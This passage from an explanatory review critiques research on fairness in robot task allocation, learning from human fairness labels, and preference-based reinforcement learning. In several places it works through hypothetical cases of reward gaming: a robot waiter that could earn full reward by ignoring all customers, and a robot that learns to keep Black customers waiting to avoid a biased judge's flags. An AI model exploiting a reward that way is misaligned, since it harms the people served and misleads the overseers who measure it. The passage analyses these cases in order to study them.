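The equity robot's overall advantage, 5.00 against 4.86, is tiny. With seven participants, it amounts to one point on one questionnaire. The difference on preferences is larger, at ten points in total, but participants may have partly repeated the researchers' description of the robots when they rated them. Before the second study, the researchers told them that one robot considered only speed and the other considered both speed and preferences.

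The rise from 3.33 to 5.00 also does not show that the second formula is fairer than the first. The efficient robot's rating rose even more, from 2.67 to 4.86, although its reward had not changed. Differences in the participants, the teams or the instructions must have had a large effect. Only a direct comparison of the two fairness formulas could separate that effect from the effect of the redesign, and neither study included one.

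Participants always worked with the efficient robot first, so tiredness or changing expectations could also have influenced the comparison. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the samples were so small. They asked the last four participants which robot they would rather work with again, and two chose each robot.

The evidence against the first formula is stronger than the evidence for its replacement. Six people are too few for a precise average, but a formula that predicts perfect fairness has a serious problem if the people who should see its benefits rate fairness below the middle of the scale. But the ratings didn't show which formula was correct. The researchers interpreted them, chose a theory and set the weight, so the participants' judgment shaped the new reward only indirectly.

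### Judging from one's own position

An earlier version of the ability formula had fit outside observers' ratings well. Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, showed 95 people a one-minute animation of a robot and two humans preparing a restaurant. Chris was best at moving boxes and Pat at cutting flowers. When each did the same amount of the work they were best at, observers rated the robot's fairness in this respect 5.61 out of 7. When the robot moved boxes that Chris could have moved, the rating was 4.14.

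Chang and colleagues, citing a study of preschool children, argued that it shouldn't matter whether judges were observers or had a stake in the result, because people can imagine another person's position. After the bakery ratings, *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* suggested that point of view does matter, and that its most able participants had judged the robot from their own position rather than as a supervisor might.

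This is plausible, but the two tasks also differed. In the restaurant, Chris and Pat had different strengths, so each could do more suitable work without taking any from the other. In the bakery, two people could both be best at letters, and a robot that gave one of them more letters would have to give the other fewer. The restaurant's observers never had to judge that conflict, and they might have sided with the most able decorator if they had.

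The second Tetris experiment gives better evidence that being favoured affects how fair players think a distribution is, because chance decided who got more blocks. Favoured players and their partners played the same games, yet their average fairness ratings differed by about a point on a five-point scale. The favoured players rated the unequal distribution about as highly as players with equal shares rated theirs.

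Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, use a fairness formula that depends on whether the person judging is watching or taking part. Suppose a person and two robot arms have three balls to clear from a table. The person takes one, one robot takes two and the other takes none. For someone watching, the score is minus the sum of every member's distance from an equal share, which is −2. For the person taking part, the formula counts only their own distance from an equal share, so the score is 0, the best possible.

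In Habibian and Losey's experiment with real robot arms, participants preferred to keep working with teams that both made the person's role clear and considered fairness. Ignoring the other members' shares did little harm because those members were robots. In the factory, a reward based only on one worker's share would leave out the other worker.

The bakery studies have a similar gap, since a program played the less able teammate. In the second study, the efficient robot gave this teammate no rounds on its best task, and the equity robot gave it 3.57. A real person in that position might have preferred the first formula, which gives the teammate five of the eight letters kits in the worked example. The researchers say they don't know how well the equity formula matches the views of less able team members.

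This also makes the ratings weaker evidence that the first formula was wrong. A low rating from the more able teammate could mean that the formula measures fairness badly, or that this person would lose an advantage under it. Ratings from both teammates would help designers tell which. If they revise the reward after hearing only from the more able teammate, they risk shifting it in that person's favour.

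### When people give their ratings

The bakery participants rated each robot once, after eight rounds, but opinions can change during a task. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues had 40 people play two-minute games of Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped the players shoot down enemies. Afterwards, participants watched a recording of each game and rated the helper's fairness at the start, middle and end. The helper's bias favoured half of the participants and, for the other half, their opponent.

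When the helper was biased in the first minute and even-handed in the second, the average rating fell from 2.88 out of 5 to 1.92 and recovered only to 2.22. When the bias came in the second minute, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.25 and then dropped to 1.82. Both games had one minute of biased help, but a questionnaire at the end would have given different results for each. Games with equal help throughout averaged only 3.35.

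In a second experiment with pairs of human players, those who expected equal help judged biased help more harshly. Descriptions of a robot can therefore affect its ratings. This is another reason for caution about the bakery study that told participants what each robot would consider.

Designers could also use ratings while the robot is working. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, plans methods that let robots adapt to users' feedback in real time. Ahmad and Fukuchi, in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, propose a model of how people's sense of fairness develops during a task, which could reduce how often they are interrupted with questions. Other researchers have people label biased behaviour and train robots directly on the labels. With two workers, any of these methods would still need a rule for cases in which one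 finds a decision fairer than the other does.

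## Learning from people who mark behaviour as unfair

A low rating at the end of a task doesn't show which of the robot's decisions caused it. Labels are more precise because a person marks a particular action as unfair, and training makes the agent less likely to repeat it. Researchers have explored this idea with a simulated robot waiter, bandit algorithms and loan decisions. Other experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from it, so their labels may not reflect what they would otherwise accept.

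### A robot waiter with a bias detector

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*, trained a robot to serve customers in a simulated restaurant. In each episode one customer asks for service, and the robot has to walk over and respond. The robot's state includes the customer's race, gender, age, disability and skin colour, so it can learn to treat people differently. Zhu and colleagues track four problems:

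| Problem | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Willingness | The robot doesn't respond |
| Quality | It responds from closer than 1 metre or farther than 1.5 metres |
| Priority | It takes more than 200 steps of the simulation to respond |
| Risk | It comes within half a metre of the customer |

For each problem, the gap is the difference between one group's rate and everybody else's:

gap = |P(problem | customer in the group) − P(problem | customer not in the group)|

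If the robot ignores 6% of requests from older customers and 2% of those from all other customers, the willingness gap for older customers is 0.04. The program averages these gaps across the groups to get one score for each problem.

Human judgment enters through a bias detector. Volunteers answered a questionnaire about the robot's behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues used the results to build a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into biased and unbiased. It compresses the four gap scores into three numbers and applies logistic regression, a standard formula for turning numbers into a probability. With the settings in the experiment, the robot's reward is

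reward = 4 − (willingness gap + quality gap + priority gap + risk gap)

and the program halves it whenever the classifier detects bias. Four gaps of 0.1 would earn 3.6, or 1.8 if the classifier objected.

Zhu and colleagues tried the detector with two standard training methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. The table shows the gaps in the final test. Smaller gaps are better, and the overall figure is the average of the four gaps.

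| Training method | Willingness | Quality | Priority | Risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no detector | 0.076 | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| REINFORCE with detector | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| PPO, no detector | 0.029 | 0.209 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| PPO with detector | 0.015 | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.066 |

With PPO, all four gaps shrank and the overall gap fell by 29%. With REINFORCE, the overall gap fell by 21%, but the risk gap almost doubled. Zhu and colleagues put risk in the most serious class, because a robot that comes too close can hurt someone, yet they gave all four problems the same weight in the experiment. If the risk gap counted more than about 2.3 times as much as each of the others, the REINFORCE robot would be less fair with the detector than without it.

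The scores that trigger the penalty are also noisy. The robot serves 30 customers in each round of training, or about five per racial category if the six categories are equally common, so a single ignored request changes a category's rate by 20 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues give one figure for each method and no measure of how much it would vary if they trained the robot again.

The reward, as printed, has no term for serving customers. A robot that ignored every customer would treat all groups alike and earn the full 4 points, an example of levelling down. The robots don't seem to have learned to do this, since they ignored only about 1% to 4% of requests in the recorded behaviour. The reward also treats any gap between groups as bias, whichever group it favours. A robot that took longer to reach wheelchair users because it left them more room would lose reward.

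Zhu and colleagues also didn't compare their robot with one whose state left out customers' identities. The simulation assigns identities and positions at random, so such a robot would have no way to favour a group and would show gaps only by chance. Leaving out identity would be harder for a real robot with a camera, but in this simulated restaurant the comparison would have been a useful test of whether the detector was needed.

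### How much came from the volunteers

The paper gives two accounts of its human data. According to the abstract, 24 people took part in generating 1,000 demonstrations of service. According to the description of the experiment, 24 people evaluated the robot for discrimination, and the researchers simulated 1,000 records of preferences. They then built the detector from "the simulated data from the questionnaire". Most likely, the volunteers judged a few scenarios and a program generated the 1,000 training examples from the pattern of their answers, about 42 for each volunteer. If so, the detector learned mostly from simulated judgments.

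The number of respondents is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues report that 35.7% of volunteers thought the robot responded badly to Black customers and that 21.4% saw discrimination against disabled people in another scenario. Neither percentage is possible with 24 respondents, but they match 5 and 3 out of 14. The simulated data also contained no sexism, so the later analysis left sexism out.

The volunteers could influence the reward only by affecting which combinations of gaps count as bias. The researchers chose the four problems, the distances and the time limit, and the classifier receives only the resulting gap scores. If a volunteer objected to something else, such as the robot interrupting a conversation, the classifier couldn't learn it.

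The detector's reported accuracy suggests that the volunteers' labels barely affected which rounds of training were penalised. The detector agreed 98% of the time with "manual detection", which appears to mean a cut-off of 0.5 that the researchers set by hand on the overall gap score. A program that halved the reward at that cut-off would have penalised nearly the same rounds without any volunteers. Comparing such a program with the detector would show what the human labels added, but the researchers compared only robots trained with and without the detector. It is also unclear whether the robots trained without it still earned the gap-based reward. If they didn't, the improvement could come from the researchers' formula alone.

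The study is evidence that penalising measured gaps can reduce those gaps. It doesn't show that people's judgments made the robot fairer, and no customer or volunteer rated the retrained robot.

### Flagging violations without stating the rule

The volunteers' labels had to fit four measures that engineers had already chosen. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) instead imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't write down a formula for measuring it. Their algorithm learns the regulator's standard from his objections alone.

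The setting is a bandit problem in which each option is a person with known features, such as loan applicants with an income and a repayment history. In every round the algorithm gives each applicant a probability of being the one it selects. Following Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar people deserve similar treatment, the probabilities are fair if

|πᵢ − πⱼ| ≤ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

for every pair of applicants, where πᵢ is applicant i's probability, xᵢ is that person's list of features and d is how different the overseer considers the two people to be. The algorithm doesn't know d. After each round the overseer names the pairs whose probabilities were too far apart, without indicating by how much.

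The algorithm keeps a guess of d for each pair and finds the probabilities that give the highest expected reward within those guesses. If the overseer flags a pair, the guess was too large and the algorithm lowers it. If a pair's probabilities were as far apart as the guess allowed and the overseer didn't object, the guess wasn't too large, and the algorithm can try a higher one. If the probabilities were well within the guessed limit, the lack of an objection doesn't show whether the guess was too large.

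Suppose a bank can make one loan. Applicant A has a 90% chance of repaying and applicant B has a 70% chance. The overseer would accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their chances of getting the loan, but the algorithm has to guess this limit. It first guesses 50 points, which gives A a 75% chance and B a 25% chance, and the overseer objects. It then guesses 25 points, which gives them chances of 62.5% and 37.5%, and the overseer objects again. The overseer doesn't object to a guess of 5 points, so the algorithm raises it, and the chances settle near 55% and 45%. The loan is then repaid 81% of the time, compared with 90% if the bank always chose A.

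These flags change a constraint, not the reward. Jabbari and colleagues' merit rule based fairness on the reward, whereas here the overseer can insist on something that costs the bank money. As with Claure and colleagues' guaranteed shares, regret doesn't include the loss caused by the fairness rule itself, which is nine points in the example.

Gillen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The number of violations larger than a chosen tolerance ε is at most on the order of

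k²n² log(n/ε)

where k is the number of people in each round and n is the number of features. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so serious violations eventually stop. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which means that a hundred times as many decisions produce about ten times as much regret, and the average loss per decision shrinks. The limit on violations can still be high. With ten applicants and ten features, k²n² is already 10,000. This is a worst case, and a real system might learn much faster, but the people it treats unfairly in the meantime are real applicants.

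The proof also assumes that the overseer flags every violating pair in every round, which means checking 45 pairs for ten applicants and 4,950 for a hundred. The overseer has to judge each applicant's probability of getting a loan, although people normally see only who got one. All the objections must fit a single fixed Mahalanobis distance, a measure that weights the applicants' features and their combinations. No human overseer took part. The rule also compares people only within a round, so an applicant whom the bank refused on Monday has no claim if a similar applicant gets a loan on Tuesday.

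Later work relaxes several of these conditions. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops the assumption about the form of the measure. According to *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024), that method also lets the overseer change between rounds and report a single violation instead of all of them. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) replaces the single overseer with a panel whose members each report violations by their own judgment.

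Bechavod's version makes weaker assumptions, so its guarantee is weaker. The limit on violations grows with the number of rounds raised to the power of ¾, so a hundred times as many rounds allow about 32 times as many violations, or about 46 times as many if the lender learns about repayment only from people it approves. The share of rounds with violations still shrinks towards zero, but the total has no fixed limit.

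### Lay people who corrected loan decisions

Two studies of loan decisions tested whether a system becomes fairer when real people without a technical background mark its decisions as unfair. Neither study used reinforcement learning. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) worked with a classifier that uses past loans to predict whether an applicant will have trouble paying. It makes one-off predictions and has no reward to maximise.

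In the first study, 58 participants recruited online had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 decisions. They marked as many as they liked as fair or unfair, and most also changed the weight that the classifier gave to details such as income. When Taka and colleagues retrained the classifier, they reversed the outcome of any decision a participant had marked as unfair and added the case to the training data. In the second study, 66 participants worked with 100 decisions and could only mark them as unfair or change weights. The program retrained the classifier after each response and showed the effect on two measures of group fairness. Participants could undo their last change.

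The table shows the results of pooling everyone's "unfair" labels. The approval ratio is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means parity. The error gap compares groups' rates of correct and mistaken approvals, with 0 as the best score. Consistency measures whether similar applicants get the same decision, with 1 as the best score.

| Measure | Study 1: before | Study 1: after | Study 2: before | Study 2: after |
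|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Error gap, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Error gap, marital status | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Error gap, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

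In the first study, both group fairness measures improved slightly, but two measures of individual fairness got worse, consistency by about 1% and the Theil index by 7%. In the second study, group fairness improved for marital status and declined for gender and age, even though participants could see the effect of each label. The declines were larger when participants' changes to the weights were included, with the approval ratio falling from 0.68 to 0.53 for age and to 0.78 for gender. The gender ratio was then below 0.8, the level that Taka and colleagues treat as fair. They describe it as staying above 0.8, which is true only without the weight changes.

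An earlier study, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022), had a more favourable result. It let ordinary users adjust a simpler loan model, and Taka and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, report that fairness increased. But it used only one fairness measure, for one feature. In the later studies, a single measure could support a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion, depending on which measure was chosen.

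Pooling the labels was part of the problem. In the second study, Taka and colleagues retrained a separate classifier on each participant's labels. The error gap for age narrowed by 5% on average in these classifiers but widened by 13% in the one trained on everyone's labels. The program showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people labelled the same cases, sometimes in conflicting ways.

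It is also unclear what participants meant by "unfair". In the second study, 31 of the 66 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose one about not disadvantaging protected groups, and only 9 chose one about treating similar people alike. In the first study, more participants changed the weight for car ownership than for any other detail, cutting it by 63% on average, and those who changed the weight for income roughly quadrupled it. Many may have thought that a fair decision depends on what an applicant can afford. A classifier that followed this idea closely could score worse on parity between age groups, because income varies with age. The decline in group fairness therefore does not prove that people labelled badly.

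Reversing the outcome can also misrepresent what a participant meant. The training data record whether borrowers had trouble paying, so an objection to a refusal is recorded as if the applicant were known to be a good borrower, when the participant may have meant only that the reason for the refusal was bad. This method wouldn't work for a robot, because a loan decision has only one alternative, while a robot that approached a customer unfairly could have done many other things, and the label doesn't show which of them would have been fair.

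### People act differently when they teach a machine

All these methods treat a label as a measurement of what a person thinks is fair. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people behave differently when they know that a machine is learning. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they consider insulting.

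Participants played 24 rounds as the second player and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The group that believed it was training an AI rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, and accepted fair offers about as often as the other group.

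Participants may have done this as an investment, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore included a group whose AI would play only against others. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and its results were not significantly different from those of people who trained an AI for themselves. Both training groups also rejected more fair offers than the control group did, probably because they were less willing to accept $4.

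Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants very little. The program picked one round at random and paid out 5% of the participant's earnings from it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round came up, or about 0.6 cents averaged over the 24 rounds. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, and the control group didn't, so some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

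People who change their behaviour to train an AI may keep the change after the training ends. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments in which people changed their responses to teach an AI to make fair proposals. When participants returned and were told that they were no longer training an AI, those who had trained one earlier still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

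It is less certain why people do this. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article about the 2024 experiments, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the setting may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports this explanation. In that study, the AI was learning how to respond to proposals that participants would make later, so accepting low offers would have earned them more both immediately and afterwards. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation.

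A consent form may not be enough to change how people respond to unfair offers. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their responses train an AI, but most didn't read the information about how the responses would be used. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. People chose whether to read, so readers may have cared more about fairness from the start. Either way, one set of training data can contain judgments from two groups with different standards.

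The same person can give a designer different answers depending on whether they know a robot is learning from them. Suppose 55% of workers would accept a 70/30 split of parts on a normal day, but only 45% would accept it when they know they are teaching the robot. A program that infers preferences from the majority's choices would classify the split as acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second. Neither answer is obviously the true one. People may think harder about principles when they teach, so a designer who wants to know how a robot ought to behave might prefer the answers they give then, but one who wants to predict which splits workers will put up with needs their everyday answers.

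Labelling can also complicate later tests. If workers come to expect more equality after a week of labelling a robot's decisions, they may rate the retrained robot harshly even if it has improved. Ratings from workers who did no labelling would avoid this problem.

### Prejudice and strategy in the labels

The participants in the ultimatum game used their influence to ask for fairness, but other people have used theirs to teach harmful behaviour. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and the account was offline within 16 hours.

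A judge can have a similar effect without intending harm. Suppose the restaurant robot loses reward whenever a judge flags late service, and the judge flags 80% of White customers' delays but only 40% of Black customers' delays. A White customer and a Black customer ask for service together, and the robot can reach only one of them on time. If it alternates which of them it serves first, it gets an average of 0.6 flags per pair. If it always serves the White customer first, it gets 0.4. The robot would therefore learn to keep Black customers waiting, and because the number of flags would fall by a third, anyone who used flags to measure fairness would conclude that it had improved.

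Gillen and colleagues' guarantee does not protect against an overseer who sees people of different ethnic origins as very different. Such an overseer will accept large gaps between those groups' chances of getting a loan. As long as the overseer is consistent, the algorithm will learn that standard accurately and rarely violate it.

Prejudiced judges are hard to filter out. In Taka and colleagues' first study, feedback from about a quarter of the participants made the approval ratio for gender worse. Some of them may have been prejudiced, but others may have been thinking about income or car ownership rather than gender. The participants' age, gender and ethnicity didn't explain the differences. Taka and colleagues consider ignoring "bad actors" but note that which feedback counts as bad depends on the fairness measure. A developer who discards everyone whose labels lower a particular fairness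 score is in effect optimising that score again.

Records of what happened are a better check than the labels. In the example with the biased judge, the problem would be immediately obvious from a log of waiting times by race. Zhu and colleagues' four gaps could also serve as a check if the designers kept them separate from the classifier and used them to test it.

Judges with a stake in the result may see fairness from their own position, and they can also label strategically. Suppose the factory robot earns 1 for each part fitted in time and loses 0.5 for each flag. The faster worker fits 90% of parts in time and the slower worker 60%. The slower worker flags every part that goes to the faster one, and the faster worker flags a fifth of the parts that go to the slower one. A part is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 with the faster worker and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 with the slower one, so the robot gives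 the slower worker everything. If the workers swapped flagging habits, the values would be 0.8 with the faster worker and 0.1 with the slower one, and the faster worker would get everything. In both cases the robot gives every part to the worker who flags more, so both workers have a reason to flag every part they don't get.

Asking each worker to choose between two recorded shifts would limit the extra influence of those who complain often, because each answer counts once. A worker could still always choose the shift that gave them the larger share.

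## Learning a fair reward from comparisons of behaviour

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people choose between examples of behaviour, such as two recorded shifts, and a program infers a reward from their choices and then trains an agent on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate or write a formula for. Comparisons therefore seem suited to fairness, since few people could say how much extra weight a slower worker deserves. But the robot will become fairer only if the judges want fairness and the learned reward has a form that can express it.

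### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern version of the method. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equally good or declines to compare them.
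3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The third process needs a link between rewards and choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the sums are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. If A's sum is higher by 1, the chance of choosing A is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

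The loss measures how badly the model predicted a choice. It is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. For example, if the model predicts a total reward of 12 for clip A and 11 for clip B, it gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. After a choice of B, training raises the predicted rewards for what happened in B and lowers those for what happened in A. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person declined to compare.

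Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of their own feedback. For standard robot tasks and Atari games, the judges were contractors who read one or two sentences about each task and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The researchers also ran experiments with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The human judges rated how well an agent did a task the researchers had set, and were not asked what was fair.

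### Why the ordinary version has no reason to be fair

An ordinary reward model assigns one number to each step, and training maximises the sum. If judges compare clips of the factory robot by output, the robot learns to maximise output and the slower worker gets nothing, as with a hand-written reward.

Even judges who care about fairness can't tell from a two-second clip how the robot divided the work over a whole shift, because the clip may show just one part being handed over. Longer clips or a display of each worker's total would fix that.

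The other obstacle is the form of the reward. Suppose the model learns an average reward of f for each part that goes to the faster worker and s for each part that goes to the slower one. A shift of 100 parts then scores 100f if the faster worker gets them all, 100s if the slower worker does, and 50f + 50s if they are split evenly. The even split is always halfway between the extremes, so it can't score above both, although many judges would rank it there. A robot trained on this reward gives every part to one worker unless f equals s, in which case all splits score the same. Engineers could get round this by adding each worker's total so far to the state, or by using a reward model that takes the whole history as input, an option that Christiano and colleagues mention for other purposes.

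### A Gini function inside the comparison

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, change the form of the reward instead. Their method works as follows:

1. At each step, the reward model gives several numbers, one for each person or objective that the agent serves.
2. The program adds up each component over the clip, discounting later rewards.
3. The generalized Gini function turns these totals into one score. It counts the lowest total in full, the next lowest at half, the one after that at a quarter, and so on.
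4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses these scores in place of the summed rewards, and the program fits the reward model to the judges' choices with the same loss as before.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training method that the robot waiter also used, adjusts the policy to maximise the same Gini function. At each update, a gain in the component with the lowest return counts in full and a gain in the next lowest counts at half.

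The agent then produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. The table applies the two versions to policies A and B from earlier. Policy A gives two people 10 and 2, and policy B gives them 6 and 5.

| Score in the formula | A | B | Predicted chance that the judge chooses B | Loss if the judge chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 27% | 1.31 |
| Gini, weights 1 and ½ | 7 | 8 | 73% | 0.31 |

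The ordinary model doesn't predict that a judge will choose B, so its rewards have to change when one does, while the Gini version already predicts that choice. The Gini version can also rank an even split above giving everything to either worker, because it adds up each worker's outcomes before weighing the totals against each other. In the factory, an even split produces 45 and 30 fitted parts and scores 52.5. Giving everything to the faster worker scores 45, and giving everything to the slower one scores 30.

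The method applies the Gini function to the actual totals in each clip during the comparisons, but to expected returns during policy training. The two scores can differ when who gets what depends on chance, as in the earlier coin flip. In their 2026 paper, Siddique and colleagues argue that only the score for expected returns can properly guarantee fairness.

### Otters, gold and traffic lights

Siddique and colleagues tested the method in three simulations:

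| Simulation | Components of the reward | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Population densities of sea otters and northern abalone | Introducing or limiting otters and preventing poaching |
| Gathering | Gold, gems and stones collected | Movement on a 5 × 5 grid |
| Traffic | Waiting times on the four sides of a junction | The traffic lights |

Each simulation has a built-in conflict or imbalance. Otters and abalone are both endangered, and otters eat abalone. On the grid, gold and gems are worth 1 each and stones 0.4, but there are twice as many stones as gems or pieces of gold. At the junction, some roads carry more cars than others.

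The two baselines were PPO alone and ordinary preference-based learning, both of which aim for the highest total. Siddique and colleagues trained each method at least five times and compared the Gini score, the coefficient of variation, and the lowest and highest components. In all three simulations, their method had the highest Gini score and the lowest coefficient of variation, and it did best for the worst-off component. At the junction, total waiting time was slightly higher, because the lights gave more priority to roads with fewer cars.

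A simulated judge supplied all the preferences in these tests, and Siddique and colleagues leave human feedback to future work. They don't specify the rule the judge followed, but they describe the preferences as "welfare-based", which suggests it used the same Gini function. If so, the experiment used one formula to generate the choices, shape the reward model, train the policy and measure the result. That would make it a useful check that the algorithm can learn from choices that follow the formula, but not evidence about what people consider fair.

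The "users" in two of the simulations aren't people either. Conservationists may have good reasons to keep both species alive, but gold and stones can't be treated unfairly. The junction comes closest to fairness between people, but its result depends on treating each side of the road as one user. If a side's score is its average wait, a driver on a side with 10 cars counts ten times as much as a driver on a side with 100.

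The baselines also limit what the tests can show. Both maximise a total, so almost any working method that maximises a Gini function should look fairer. The 2020 method of Siddique and colleagues maximises the same function when the rewards are known. A comparison with that method would have shown how much fairness or performance the agent loses by learning the rewards from choices.

### What comparisons can reveal

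A Gini function in the formula makes it possible to learn a fair reward but doesn't ensure it, because the preference for fairness has to come from the judges. For example, a judge who cares only about total output tends to prefer A to B. The model can fit this judge by learning two components that are always equal to each other: 8 and 8 for A, and 7⅓ and 7⅓ for B. Their Gini scores are 12 and 11, the same as the true totals. These components no longer describe the two workers, and because they are equal, there is no inequality to penalise, so policy training maximises output.

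Even if a judge does follow the Gini function, comparisons can't show which component belongs to which person. The function is symmetric, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so A scores 7 whichever worker has the 10. Swapping the two components throughout the reward model doesn't change its predictions, so no number of comparisons could reveal that they were swapped.

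The swap may do no harm in training, because the same policy is best under either labelling. It becomes a problem if someone wants to check how the slower worker fared, guarantee that worker a minimum, or make up for last week's unfair treatment.

The factory has an easy remedy, which is to count each worker's fitted parts. The judge's choices then don't have to reveal the workers' outcomes, and they can reveal the judge's welfare function instead. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study this reverse problem. They assume that the judge ranks options by a power mean, which for n people with equal weights is

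M = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

This ranks options in the same order as α-fairness with α = 1 − p, so p = 1 corresponds to the average and the limit as p approaches 0 corresponds to Nash welfare.

Each choice narrows the possible range of p. A judge who consistently prefers B to A must have a p below about 0.66. If the same judge also prefers returns of 5 and 4 to A's 10 and 2, p must be below 0, because both pairs multiply to 20 and Nash welfare (p = 0) ranks them equally. This is close to the indirect approach that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggested for measuring how much people value racial equality.

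Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if everyone's weight is known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the judge may favour particular people, the program also has to learn each person's weight, and the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of people. Learning is still possible if the judge makes random mistakes, but it takes more comparisons. The approach requires a figure for how much each person benefits from each option, which is easy to get for fitted parts but much harder for a decision like closing a school.

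A model can also predict a judge's choices well while having the wrong weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows this for judges who add up weighted features of each option. If the learner can't choose which pairs the judge sees, it can often learn to predict choices efficiently, but for many kinds of data it can't recover the weights, even when the judge makes no mistakes. If it can choose the pairs, it can recover the weights efficiently too. Suppose the two workers in the factory nearly always do well or badly on the same days. Judges would prefer the good days, and a designer would learn little from their choices about how they would trade one worker's output against the other's. To learn that, the designer should show them shifts in which one worker gains and the other loses.

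### When the judge declines to choose

Shifts like these are also the hardest to compare. Christiano and colleagues discard a pair when the judge can't compare the clips, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that a refusal to choose can itself be informative, because it may show that two objectives conflict. In their model the judge has four possible answers, and each gets a score based on the differences between the clips on each objective:

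- **First clip better:** half the sum of the differences.
- **Second clip better:** the same number with the opposite sign.
- **Equally good:** a constant.
- **Incomparable:** another constant, plus γ times the spread of the differences. (This γ measures sensitivity to conflict and has nothing to do with discounting.)

The probability of an answer is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e to the power of each of the four answers' scores. In the earlier example, A gives one person 4 more than B and the other 3 less. With the settings Drago and colleagues use in their test, the judge would answer "incomparable" about 70% of the time. If one clip instead gave the first person 4 more and the second person 3 more, the judge would choose it 89% of the time.

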